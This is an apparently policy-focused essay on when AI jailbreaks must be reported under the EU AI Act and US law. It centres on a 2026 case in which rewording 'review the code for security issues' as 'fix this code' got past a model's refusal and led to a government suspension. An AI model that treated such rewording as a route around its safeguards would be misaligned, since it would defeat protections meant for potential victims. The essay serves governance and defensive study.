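# When a jailbreak becomes a reportable incident under AI law

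## What a jailbreak is and what an incident report is for

A jailbreak, also called a bypass, is a technique that gets an AI model to produce what its safeguards should block. The blocked material might be working code for an attack on a computer network, advice on making a poison, or something much less harmful. In most countries, a new jailbreak used to concern only the person who found it and the company that made the model. The European Union and several American states have since passed laws requiring AI companies to report certain incidents to a government, so the companies now have to work out whether a jailbreak is one of them. That depends on which safeguard failed, what people did with the jailbreak, and how the law defines an incident.

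### Layers of safeguards

Leading AI models have several safeguards, which are measures to keep a model from helping with harm. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a post by the company that makes the Claude models, describes one set. The company trains the model to decline dangerous requests. Classifiers, which are smaller AI systems running alongside the model, check requests and answers and cut off exchanges that look harmful. Afterwards, the company searches its records for patterns of misuse. No single layer is reliable, but an attacker who gets past one may be stopped by the next. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a supplement to the International AI Safety Report, illustrates this "defence in depth" as slices of Swiss cheese, where harm gets through only if the holes in every slice line up.

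A jailbreak can get past one layer of safeguards without producing a harmful answer. A prompt that slips past a classifier, for example, must still get a harmful answer out of the model behind it. The layers also differ greatly in strength. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) reports that attacks on an undefended model succeeded about 74% of the time. Adding a guard model, a separate AI that screens the exchange, cut the rate to 3%. With five of the six other safeguards tested, the rate stayed within the margin of error of having no defence. A jailbreak that gets past the guard model would therefore be much more notable than one that gets past any of those five.

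How much a jailbreak matters also depends on what the developer chooses to block. Classifiers make mistakes, so Anthropic deliberately has its own block some requests that are probably harmless, a buffer it calls a safety margin. A jailbreak can therefore get the model to do something its safeguards should have stopped, but that isn't dangerous. Anthropic calls these minor jailbreaks and expects many of them.

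People usually classify bypasses that reach further by their breadth. A narrow jailbreak unblocks one specific behaviour and little else, while a universal jailbreak is a single technique that unblocks a wide range of harmful behaviours. Suppose the maker of a homework tutor has set it up to give hints but never finished answers. If a pupil finds a way of asking that makes the tutor write out long-division problems in full, but that fails on fractions and essays, the jailbreak is narrow. A trick that gets finished work out of the tutor in every subject is the equivalent of a universal jailbreak.

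Universal jailbreaks are the more worrying sort. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, had found one in every system it had examined by the time it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025, but the effort required had changed. One system took an expert 10 minutes to jailbreak using a weakness that was already public. Another, released six months apart from it, took more than seven hours and required a new attack. Both attacks targeted biological misuse, which developers guard against more heavily than almost anything else. Results are still uneven in 2026. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes research that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models.

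Even a narrow jailbreak can have serious consequences. In June 2026, Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 under export controls that the US government imposed in response to a report of a bypass the company regards as minor. People can disagree this sharply about how severe a jailbreak is because the industry has no agreed way to measure it, although there is now a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks.

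### From flaw to harm

People use the word "jailbreak" for four different things. The first is a flaw in a model's safeguards, which exists whether or not anyone has noticed it. The second is a demonstration, in which someone shows that the flaw is real by getting a blocked answer out of the model. The third is misuse, in which someone exploits the flaw for a harmful purpose. The fourth is harm, such as an illness, a hospital network outage or a loss of money. Any of these can happen without the next.

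Many demonstrations come from red-teaming, which means attacking one's own or a client's system to find its weaknesses. A red-teamer who gets a model to explain how to build something dangerous has demonstrated a flaw, but nobody has built the thing. AISI cautions that a model's compliance with such a request may be a poor guide to risk, because the information may be inaccurate or a novice may be unable to use it.

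Cybersecurity has long treated these stages separately. For example, a clinic's booking website might have a bug that lets one patient open another patient's records. A researcher notices the bug, confirms it with two test accounts of her own, and reports it to the clinic. The clinic now has a vulnerability, and the people who need to know are those who can fix it. They prioritize the bug, write a fix and install it. Publicizing the bug before then would mostly help people who want to steal the records.

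If a thief finds the bug first and copies four thousand records, the clinic has had a breach. It still needs to repair the website, but that won't help the patients whose records were copied. They need to know about the theft so that they can watch for fraud. A regulator may also want to know why the clinic left the records exposed.

Separate institutions handle vulnerabilities and breaches. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, CERT/CC, a coordination centre at the Software Engineering Institute in the United States, has since 1988 received vulnerability reports, coordinated fixes among the affected vendors and managed the embargo until a fix is released. Breach notices go to other bodies, such as the attorney general in many American states. Most vulnerabilities never lead to breaches, and handling them is routine maintenance. The UK government's *When AI leaves the lab* reports that in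 a pilot using AI models to look for flaws in public-sector code, every finding still had to wait in the ordinary repair queue.

Comparing jailbreaks to security holes in websites is useful but imperfect, because a patch usually closes a hole in a website for good. Wei and Heim (2025) point out in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* that AI failures are probabilistic and harder to fix inside the model. Because the same prompt may work once and fail the next time, Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) recommends that a report about a model's bad outputs include figures for how often they appear, as well as a description of the flaw and the steps to reproduce it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave are more hopeful about repairs because some methods let a defender block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples.

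The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, has tried to give governments a common vocabulary for this line from flaw to harm. Under the definitions that Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, drew up for it, an AI incident is an event or circumstance in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm must be of a listed kind:

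- injury or harm to people's health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

Use of an AI system includes deliberate misuse, so an attack carried out with a jailbroken model is an incident once it does damage. An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident. This includes near misses, which could have caused harm but did not.

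Wei and Heim define an incident differently, as any event that caused harm or could have, so a near miss counts. They use "hazard" for the faulty condition of the system and "situation" for that condition once the system interacts with the outside world. The two vocabularies overlap enough to cause confusion.

| Stage | The clinic's website | An AI model | OECD term | Wei and Heim's term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
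| Flaw | The bug sits in the code | A weakness sits in the safeguards | AI hazard, if a listed harm could plausibly follow | Hazard, or situation once the system is in use |
| Demonstration | A researcher opens one test account from another | A red-teamer gets a blocked answer | As above | As above |
| Misuse without harm | A thief gets in, but the clinic locks him out before he copies anything | An attacker gets code from the model, but the target's defences hold | AI hazard (near miss) | Incident (near miss) |
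| Harm | The thief copies the records | The attack shuts down a hospital network | AI incident | Incident (harm event) |

In the OECD's terms, a dangerous jailbreak is a hazard as soon as it exists and becomes part of an incident only if somebody is harmed. The homework tutor's jailbreak is probably neither, because doing a student's long division harms nobody. The classification in the row for demonstrations is the least certain. It is hard to say that a test nearly caused harm if the testers keep the dangerous answer to themselves, but much easier if they post the method on social media.

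### Why governments want reports

A government that receives a report of a dangerous bypass in time can warn the banks or hospitals that an attacker might target, which the developer may be unable to do. Reports can also help companies learn from each other. A technique that works on one company's model may work on a competitor's, and without some exchange of reports each company has to discover that for itself. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) gives this kind of learning as the main reason for a shared international format, because policymakers and organisations can learn from harms that others have already suffered and prevent a repeat.

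Near misses are especially useful for learning because they are so common. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm. They also cite an estimate that near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events. Nobody knows whether AI systems fail in similar proportions. If they do, a government that receives reports only of harmful incidents will miss most of what it could have learned.

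The remaining reason is accountability, and some evidence suggests that compulsory reports change behaviour. Wei and Heim cite Kesari, who found that when American states required companies to report data breaches to the attorney general, identity theft complaints fell by about 10% on average. Companies probably took more care because they knew they would have to disclose breaches.

Learning from incidents can conflict with holding companies accountable for them. People speak more freely when they won't be punished, but a regulator that has promised not to punish a company cannot hold it accountable. American aviation addresses this by having an outside agency collect reports. Pilots and other staff voluntarily send safety reports to NASA, which does not regulate airlines. NASA removes the names, and with some exceptions the aviation regulator may not use the reports for enforcement. The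 scheme has collected more than two million reports since 1975, but it is hard to copy. When the railways tried, only 23 of about 800 American rail companies joined. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers, who compete fiercely and share little, would be more willing to join.

### The five parts of a reporting rule

Anyone who writes a reporting rule has to settle five things:

1. Who must report. It could be the model's developer, a business that has built a product on the model, or both.
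2. What event triggers the duty. This is the reporting trigger, and most of the difficulty with jailbreaks lies here.
3. What the company must know before the duty applies. A rule can demand proof that the event happened or settle for a reasonable suspicion.
4. How long the company has. The reporting clock consists of a time limit and the moment from which it runs.
5. Who receives the report. It could be a regulator, a security agency, or a body with no power to punish anyone.

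A rule might require the clinic to report a theft of patient records to the state attorney general within three days of having good reason to believe the theft took place.

Small choices in the wording of the trigger have large effects. Some state breach laws exempted encrypted data because a thief cannot read it without the key. Kesari found that companies then did not disclose breaches even when the thief had also taken the key. Complaints about data breaches fell by about 13% in states that ended the exemption for those cases.

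It is harder for an AI company than for a clinic to know whether a breach has occurred. A clinic's log file can show that somebody copied the records, but deciding whether a model's answer amounts to a successful bypass often takes judgement, and companies increasingly leave that judgement to other models. In the experiments for *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, the automated grader refused to assess 240 of 8,003 responses. A second grader, from a different developer, judged 167 of those to be breaches. A company that counted the refusals as "no breach" would have believed in good faith that its safeguards were stronger than they were, and would have had nothing to report from those responses.

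Reporting deadlines also pose a problem, because the facts of a serious case take time to establish. Wei and Heim suggest requiring a brief notice soon after discovery and the details later. A full account of a working jailbreak tells readers how to repeat it, so whoever receives the report has to be able to keep it secret.

### Harm as the trigger

Most of the new laws require companies to report only at a late stage. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) concluded that the EU's AI Act and California's frontier AI law, SB 53, in most cases require a company to report only after harm has occurred. People usually find a jailbreak well before then. The central question is what obligations, if any, a company has to a government in the meantime.

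There is a decent case for requiring a report only after a jailbreak causes harm. A company and a regulator can both recognise a death or a ruined network. Finding a jailbreak is routine, and AISI found a universal one in every system it tested, so a rule that made the existence of a jailbreak reportable would apply to every model all the time. Regulators would receive more notices than they could handle and learn little from them.

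Gomez and colleagues respond that a developer may see in its own records that a model has helped somebody with a weapon, but may never hear what that person does next, because it happens elsewhere. If the duty to report depends on harm, the one company that saw the warning has no duty to pass it on. Public health has dealt with this problem for decades. Under the World Health Organization's rules, a country must report even a single case of smallpox.

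Gomez and colleagues would copy that approach for a short list of AI events. They say three conditions together justify it: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without intervention, and no single party can see both the danger and its result. A universal jailbreak that gets a widely used model to help with biological weapons could plausibly meet all three once someone has begun to use it. A jailbreak that gets a homework tutor to do long division meets none. Most real bypasses fall somewhere between, and near misses are hard to catch even for people looking for them. Gomez and colleagues included a test for near misses in their own scheme, but when they ran ten incidents through it, it classed an alleged plot to use the poison ricin as needing no international response.

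## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same AI model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing, a programme in which trusted partners use Anthropic's strongest models to find and fix security flaws. Fable 5 had much stronger safeguards and went on sale to the public, but stayed on the market for less than four days. Anthropic had repeatedly described models of this class as too good at hacking for general release, so it was relying on Fable 5's safeguards to make a public version safe.

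### From a phone call to a shutdown

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the US government, AISI, outside firms and the company's own staff spent thousands of hours red-teaming the safeguards before the launch, and nobody found a universal jailbreak. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company had told the government about the release several times and that officials had not objected.

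Researchers at Amazon then ran their own tests. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and had announced that it was selling Fable 5 to its cloud customers. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) gives the fullest account of what followed. The researchers found a jailbreak, and Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials during a scheduled call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. He added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's leading models.

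That version comes from people familiar with Amazon. But *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico report that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model, and Axios reported that at least five other companies also called senior officials. In every version, the government learned of the jailbreak from a third party, and Anthropic had no control over when officials heard about it or how serious it sounded.

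Accounts of Friday, June 12 also conflict. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat it did not describe. Officials say they had spent hours asking Anthropic to cooperate and turned to export controls as a last resort. At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story in News Times, quotes the letter. Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. He threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. President Trump had approved the decision, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Washington Examiner's *Amazon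 researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*.

Under the order, American users could keep using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. By about 10 p.m., the company had switched off both models for everyone.

### What the bypass produced

The best public description of Amazon's technique is in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. Katie Moussouris, the security expert who runs the firm, wrote it after Anthropic sent her the research paper, and she believed she was the only outside expert who had read it. The researchers used open-source code with known vulnerabilities and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused when they asked it to "review the code for security issues", but it wrote repairs when they asked it to "fix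 this code". The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested those repairs.

Moussouris says this was not a bypass, because defenders need to make this kind of request. But it was a jailbreak, if perhaps a harmless one, because Fable 5 had refused to look for the flaws when the researchers asked directly, and rewording the request got around the refusal. Kahn (2026) explains in *‘Fix this code’* that it might not be harmless, because the model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so an attacker could use the same request to learn where a program is weak.

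Anthropic first described the results as a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. On June 30, after reviewing the evidence with the government and Amazon, Anthropic added that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. The company then tried the same tasks on weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested could reproduce the exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models.

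If Haiku 4.5 could do the work, the jailbreak gave an attacker almost nothing new. That is strong evidence about what Amazon's researchers obtained, but weaker evidence about what someone else might have obtained by trying the same wording on harder targets. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos apart, but the public mostly has to trust the company on that point.

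David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the fullest public statement of the government's case. He wrote that a trusted partner had got through the guardrails separating the consumer model from Mythos's unrestricted hacking abilities, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). Officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and Sacks said Amodei refused. Sacks argued that a bypass that lets somebody operate a cyberweapon is hard to call anything but serious. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access, so the government's complaint was partly about how Anthropic responded.

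Semafor, citing unnamed sources, reported that the government suspected a China-linked group had already used the jailbreak. If so, the case involved actual misuse rather than only a demonstration. But Semafor could not establish what evidence the government had, and Anthropic says officials never mentioned Chinese access when they discussed the jailbreak.

Amazon has said very little. During the dispute, a spokesperson said only that governments often ask for the company's advice on security risks and that the company keeps those conversations private. On June 30 its cloud business, AWS, published *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*, in which AWS's security chief, Amy Herzog, wrote that Amazon's red team had helped Anthropic improve Fable's protections. Herzog did not describe the technique or explain why Jassy had raised it with the government.

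All of these parties had something at stake. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had filed confidentially for a stock market listing that month, after a funding round that valued it at $965 billion. Admitting that its safeguards had failed badly would have been expensive. By October the company was warning prospective shareholders that government actions could cost it revenue, disrupt its business and hurt its reputation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Amazon's warning is harder to dismiss as self-serving because Amazon stood to lose money if Anthropic suffered, although it also sells access to other companies' models.

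The administration had been fighting Anthropic for months. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, and the Pentagon had responded by labelling it a supply chain risk. Sacks denied that the dispute had any connection with the export order, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. Officials also had other reasons for distrust. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 even came out. Anthropic had by then widened access to Mythos, including to a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China.

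Moussouris had ties to both sides. She serves on a committee that advises the Commerce Department, which issued the order, and Anthropic had asked for her opinion. She also signed an open letter calling for the government to reverse the order. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that nearly 150 security leaders signed it. By her own account, the colleagues who signed with her had not read the paper. An unnamed official objected that the administration saw her as a "radical Democrat", which does not address her technical points.

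The available evidence favors Anthropic's account of what Amazon's researchers got out of Fable 5. Anthropic also says that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body inside the Commerce Department, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. But nearly all of this evidence comes from Anthropic or from someone it consulted. The government may have had a better case than it was willing to publish.

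### An export order

The government acted under export control law, not an incident-reporting law. The Commerce Department did not have to show that anyone had suffered harm or that Anthropic had missed a deadline for reporting to a regulator.

Export controls limit what American companies may send abroad. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States also counts as exporting it to that person's home country, which the law calls a "deemed export". The Commerce Department normally announces new controls publicly, but it can send a private "is informed" letter telling one company that it needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that Commerce has often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. No previous letter had covered every foreign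 national in the world.

Lutnick relied on two provisions, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds problems with how he used them. The first is a regulation about military intelligence uses by specified countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but the order applied to citizens of every country, and Lutnick did not identify any military intelligence use that the models made possible. The second allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four members of Congress asked Lutnick whether his department had completed the consultation and public notice that the statute requires before imposing such controls.

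A more basic doubt is whether using an AI model over the internet counts as an export at all. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology, and Commerce has said that potential access alone is not a release. Fable 5's users see its answers but never its weights, the billions of numbers that make the model work, which stay on Anthropic's servers. Commerce has also long treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

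Commerce could reply that users can copy a model without seeing its weights through distillation, which means asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has complained about foreign laboratories doing this. The Harvard essay counters that the rules on deemed exports exclude the version of ordinary software that runs on a computer, even though a determined engineer can reconstruct the source code from it.

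Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, suggests another legal basis. Export law defines technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which could arguably cover a model's answers if they help someone build tools for cyberattacks. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models themselves, including all their harmless answers. Rozenshtein thinks Commerce could defend such a broad ban only as a precaution, because Anthropic's safeguards were not good enough to block the dangerous answers. Like the other arguments, that defense would depend on the disputed question of whether the safeguards were adequate.

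Lawyers disagree about whether the order would have survived a court challenge. Rozenshtein calls the legal framework at least "facially plausible", while a lawyer quoted by Herrera and Nolan says it is on "very shaky legal ground". Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* finds the government's case persuasive, reasoning that officials who fear a dangerous export should stop it first and settle the technical questions later. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) objects on free speech grounds, citing the 1990s disputes over encryption software, in which courts recognised computer code as a form of speech. R Street, a think tank, says an executive order issued only ten days earlier had ruled out mandatory licensing of leading AI models.

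No court has settled these legal questions. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion LegalTech, an American company, sued on June 23 to overturn the order. The company dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The government could therefore issue a similar order again.

### The fix and its cost

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington over the weekend after the shutdown. Talks had stalled by June 16 but later resumed. On June 26, Lutnick let an approved list of organisations use Mythos 5 again. He kept the restrictions on Fable 5 and, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports, reserved the right to change the licence requirements if circumstances changed. He lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide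 on July 1. DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks proactively and deal with them. The company also promised to notify the government about significant jailbreaks.

As a technical remedy, Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks that technique more than 99% of the time, and that when an attempt gets through, the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. When the classifier blocks a request, the weaker Opus 4.8 answers instead.

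The 99% figure applies to one technique that Anthropic already knew about, so it is weak evidence of how Fable 5 would handle a new one. Anthropic acknowledges that the classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Moussouris had predicted in June that any attempt to fix the behaviour would make the model less useful for defence. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she argues that routine coding and debugging are defenders' daily work, and that most of the affected organisations will never qualify for Mythos.

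Anthropic has not said how many more harmless requests the classifier now blocks, so it is hard to tell whether the tradeoff was worthwhile. The benefit looks small, though, because anyone the classifier stops can get the same vulnerabilities from Opus 4.8, the model that Fable 5 hands the request to.

### Whether the same standard would halt every release

When it shut the models down, Anthropic objected to recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users over one narrow jailbreak. The company wrote that if the government applied the same standard to everyone, it "would essentially halt all new model deployments". Whether that is true depends on the standard, and the government never published one. The four members of Congress asked Lutnick what his criteria were and whether his department had evaluated other models the same way.

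If any narrow jailbreak is enough for a recall, then Anthropic is right. AISI had found even universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, so existing models would have to come off the market along with the new ones. According to some press accounts, officials did demand safeguards that nobody could bypass, which no developer knows how to build.

Officials described a narrower standard to Axios. They did not regard other models as national security threats, because none exceeded Mythos's level of hacking ability. Any future model at or above that level would have to go through the administration before release. Most launches could go ahead under this rule, so Anthropic's "all" is an exaggeration. But it would apply to the most advanced models, and to more of them as other companies caught up.

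This standard also fits the facts of the case awkwardly. It measures a model by the most it could do without safeguards, but the jailbreak only got Fable 5 to do what much weaker models could already do. One can still reasonably argue for the standard, because only safeguards separated the public from Mythos's full abilities, and a small flaw in them might be the first sign of a larger one. That is a good reason to demand an urgent investigation, but a weaker reason to withdraw the model from everyone before the investigation has begun.

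Sacks says the decisive point was that Anthropic would neither fix the jailbreak nor withdraw the model. If so, a company could stay on the market by fixing jailbreaks quickly. But Anthropic and the government spent about two weeks reviewing the evidence and working on the safeguards, and Anthropic says it was given only 90 minutes. If developers get only 90 minutes, even a cooperative one would have to take its model offline whenever someone reported a jailbreak that officials considered serious.

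There was no agreed way to measure how serious a jailbreak was, so Amodei could call this one narrow and Sacks could call it a cyberweapon. Anthropic has since begun drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Until governments have such a scale, a company cannot predict whether reporting a jailbreak will lead to a request for a fix or to a recall. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order could discourage AI companies from being open with the government.

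Releases slowed over the next few weeks but did not stop. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on June 26 to a short list of government-approved partners. OpenAI called the government reviews unsustainable. Five days later, Fable 5 was back on sale, although Anthropic said it expected people to find more jailbreaks.

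## The European Union: serious incidents under the AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires two groups of companies to report "serious incidents", which it defines the same way for both. Developers of the most capable general models report to the AI Office, a department of the European Commission. Companies that sell AI for sensitive purposes such as hiring will mostly report to national authorities. A jailbreak by itself is almost never a serious incident. But a developer that has signed the EU's code of practice may have to tell the AI Office about a dangerous jailbreak before it hurts anyone, by updating a safety report that the Office already holds.

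### What makes an incident serious

Article 3(49) of the Act covers both incidents and malfunctions of AI systems. Either one is serious if it "directly or indirectly leads to" one of four kinds of harm:

- the death of a person, or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of obligations under EU law that are meant to protect fundamental rights;
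- serious harm to property or the environment.

A safeguard bypass probably counts as a "malfunctioning" under the AI Act. The Act does not define "incident", but the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) interprets the definition of "serious incident" for high-risk systems. The Commission treats any failure of a system function to perform as intended as a malfunction, and gives "unexpected system behaviour" as one example. A safeguard is meant to block certain answers, so it malfunctions when it lets one through.

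The words "leads to" are much harder to satisfy. A red-teamer's demonstration does not satisfy them, because it harms nobody. The Commission does relax the standard of proof for causation, so a company must report even if the malfunction only *probably* caused the harm. But the harm itself must already have occurred.

Once harm has occurred, its link to the bypass can be indirect. The Commission asks whether the harm "in its concrete form" would have occurred without the malfunction. In one of its examples, a system misreads a medical scan and a doctor then chooses the wrong treatment. The system's error indirectly caused the injury, even though the doctor made the decision. When an attacker uses a jailbroken model's code to disable a hospital, the attacker's decision comes between the model's output and the harm to patients in much the same way.

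The developer might reply that the attacker could have got the same code elsewhere. In the Fable 5 case, for example, Anthropic found that much weaker models could write the same exploit. Whether that defence works depends on what "in its concrete form" means, which the draft guidance does not settle. If the phrase refers to this attack with this code, other sources of the code are irrelevant, but if it refers to the damage to the hospital, the developer has a decent case.

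A developer could also argue that it isn't responsible for deliberate abuse, but that defence looks weak for jailbreaks. The Commission limits causation to cases in which people use a system for its intended purpose or in a "reasonably foreseeable" misuse, and it excludes harm from users' wrong and unexpected behaviour. Developers across the industry foresee jailbreaks, and the EU's code of practice calls for safeguards that are robust against them. A 2026 law that bans some AI systems from producing sexual images of real people without their consent also refers to "reasonably foreseeable circumvention" of safeguards. A developer would have a better argument if a particular attack was so novel that nobody could have expected it, although it could still have expected an attack of some kind.

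The four harms have different thresholds. A single death can count as a serious incident, whereas the California and New York laws target catastrophic risks, which start at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Serious harm to health includes hospitalization, lasting or temporary physical impairment, and psychological illness that keeps someone from significant daily activities.

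A disruption of critical infrastructure must be both serious and irreversible to be reportable, which excludes many cyberattacks. If an attack takes a hospital's computers offline for a week and the staff then restore everything from backups, the disruption is serious but probably reversible. If the hospital permanently loses its patient records, the Commission would call the disruption irreversible. The Commission also treats a disruption as irreversible when an operator has to rebuild physical infrastructure or wait years for a replacement part.

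The Commission's test for serious property damage is awkward to apply to software. Damage is serious if the owner can no longer use the property for its intended purpose, and the loss should exceed 5% of the purchase price. The test works for a burnt-out machine, but it is much less clear how to apply it when an attacker copies a company's files, since the company still has them.

A bypass comes closest to being a serious incident on its own when it affects fundamental rights, because a model's answer can itself be the harm. If someone rewords a request and gets an image generator to produce a sexual picture of a real woman without her consent, she is a victim even if nobody does anything further. But the Commission reads this part of the definition narrowly, to keep trivial cases away from regulators. It would require reports only of breaches that significantly interfere with people's rights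 on a large scale. A single picture would probably not have to be reported, but a technique that thousands of people copied might.

Since December 2, 2026, the company that makes the generator in that example has faced another risk. The ban on such images covers systems that can foreseeably produce them without significant technical modification and that lack reasonable safeguards. Those safeguards must include ways to correct misuse that people have observed or reported. If the company knew of the bypass and ignored it, it might be breaking the ban, which would arguably breach an obligation that protects fundamental rights. Even then, the report would be about the company's failure to act and the images people had made, and the discovery of the bypass would still not be reportable.

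### Deadlines for general-purpose models

Article 55(1)(c) requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable general models, to track and document serious incidents. They must also report relevant information and possible corrective measures to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. Reports are due "without undue delay", but the article doesn't set a number of days.

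The deadlines come from the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which independent experts drafted with input from industry and others. Signing it is voluntary for developers. According to *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a summary by the law firm act legal, the Commission and the member states' AI Board regard the Code as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. However, the drafters state that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

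The Code's deadlines closely match those in Article 73, which governs high-risk systems:

| Harm | General-purpose models (the Code) | High-risk systems (Article 73) |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | No separate deadline |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days | 15 days, or 2 days for a "widespread infringement" that harms people's shared interests across several countries |

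The five-day deadline matters most for jailbreaks used for hacking. It covers cyberattacks and the theft of a model's weights, neither of which Article 3(49) mentions. Under the Code, a developer should report within five days if an attacker uses its jailbroken model to seriously breach a company's network, even if nobody is hurt and the network soon recovers.

That deadline is legally weak because the Code's glossary gives priority to the Act's definitions where they conflict with the Code's. A developer could therefore argue that a cybersecurity breach is reportable only if it also leads to one of the four harms in the Act. The drafters presumably did not intend this, since it would make the five-day deadline nearly pointless, but a voluntary code cannot add a fifth harm to the Act.

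The reporting clock starts when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved in the incident, which may be long after the incident. Suppose that on May 1 an attacker permanently destroys a hospital's patient records. On May 20, a developer learns from chat logs sent by police that its model wrote the code used in the attack. If the destruction counts as a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, the developer's report is due by May 22. The clock also starts if the developer suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model led to the harm.

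A company could keep its reporting deadline from starting by not looking for incidents. The Code tries to prevent this by requiring signatories to search police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases for signs of serious incidents. Signatories must also tell users and businesses that build on their models where to send information about such incidents.

Developers report an incident in stages. The initial report covers the dates, the victims and the harm, the chain of events, the model, the material showing its involvement, the developer's response and any advice for the authorities. If the developer doesn't yet know some of this, it notes this in the report. It sends an updated report at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

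The developer may not fully explain a jailbreak until one of these later reports. By the final report, it must analyse the root cause, including the attacker's prompts and "any failures or circumventions" of the safeguards, and include any related patterns from its monitoring, such as data on near misses. The AI Office may learn how the bypass worked only weeks after learning what damage it did. To resolve the incident, the developer must adopt measures to repair the harm where possible and to assess and reduce the risk, but it doesn't have to prove that nobody can repeat the jailbreak.

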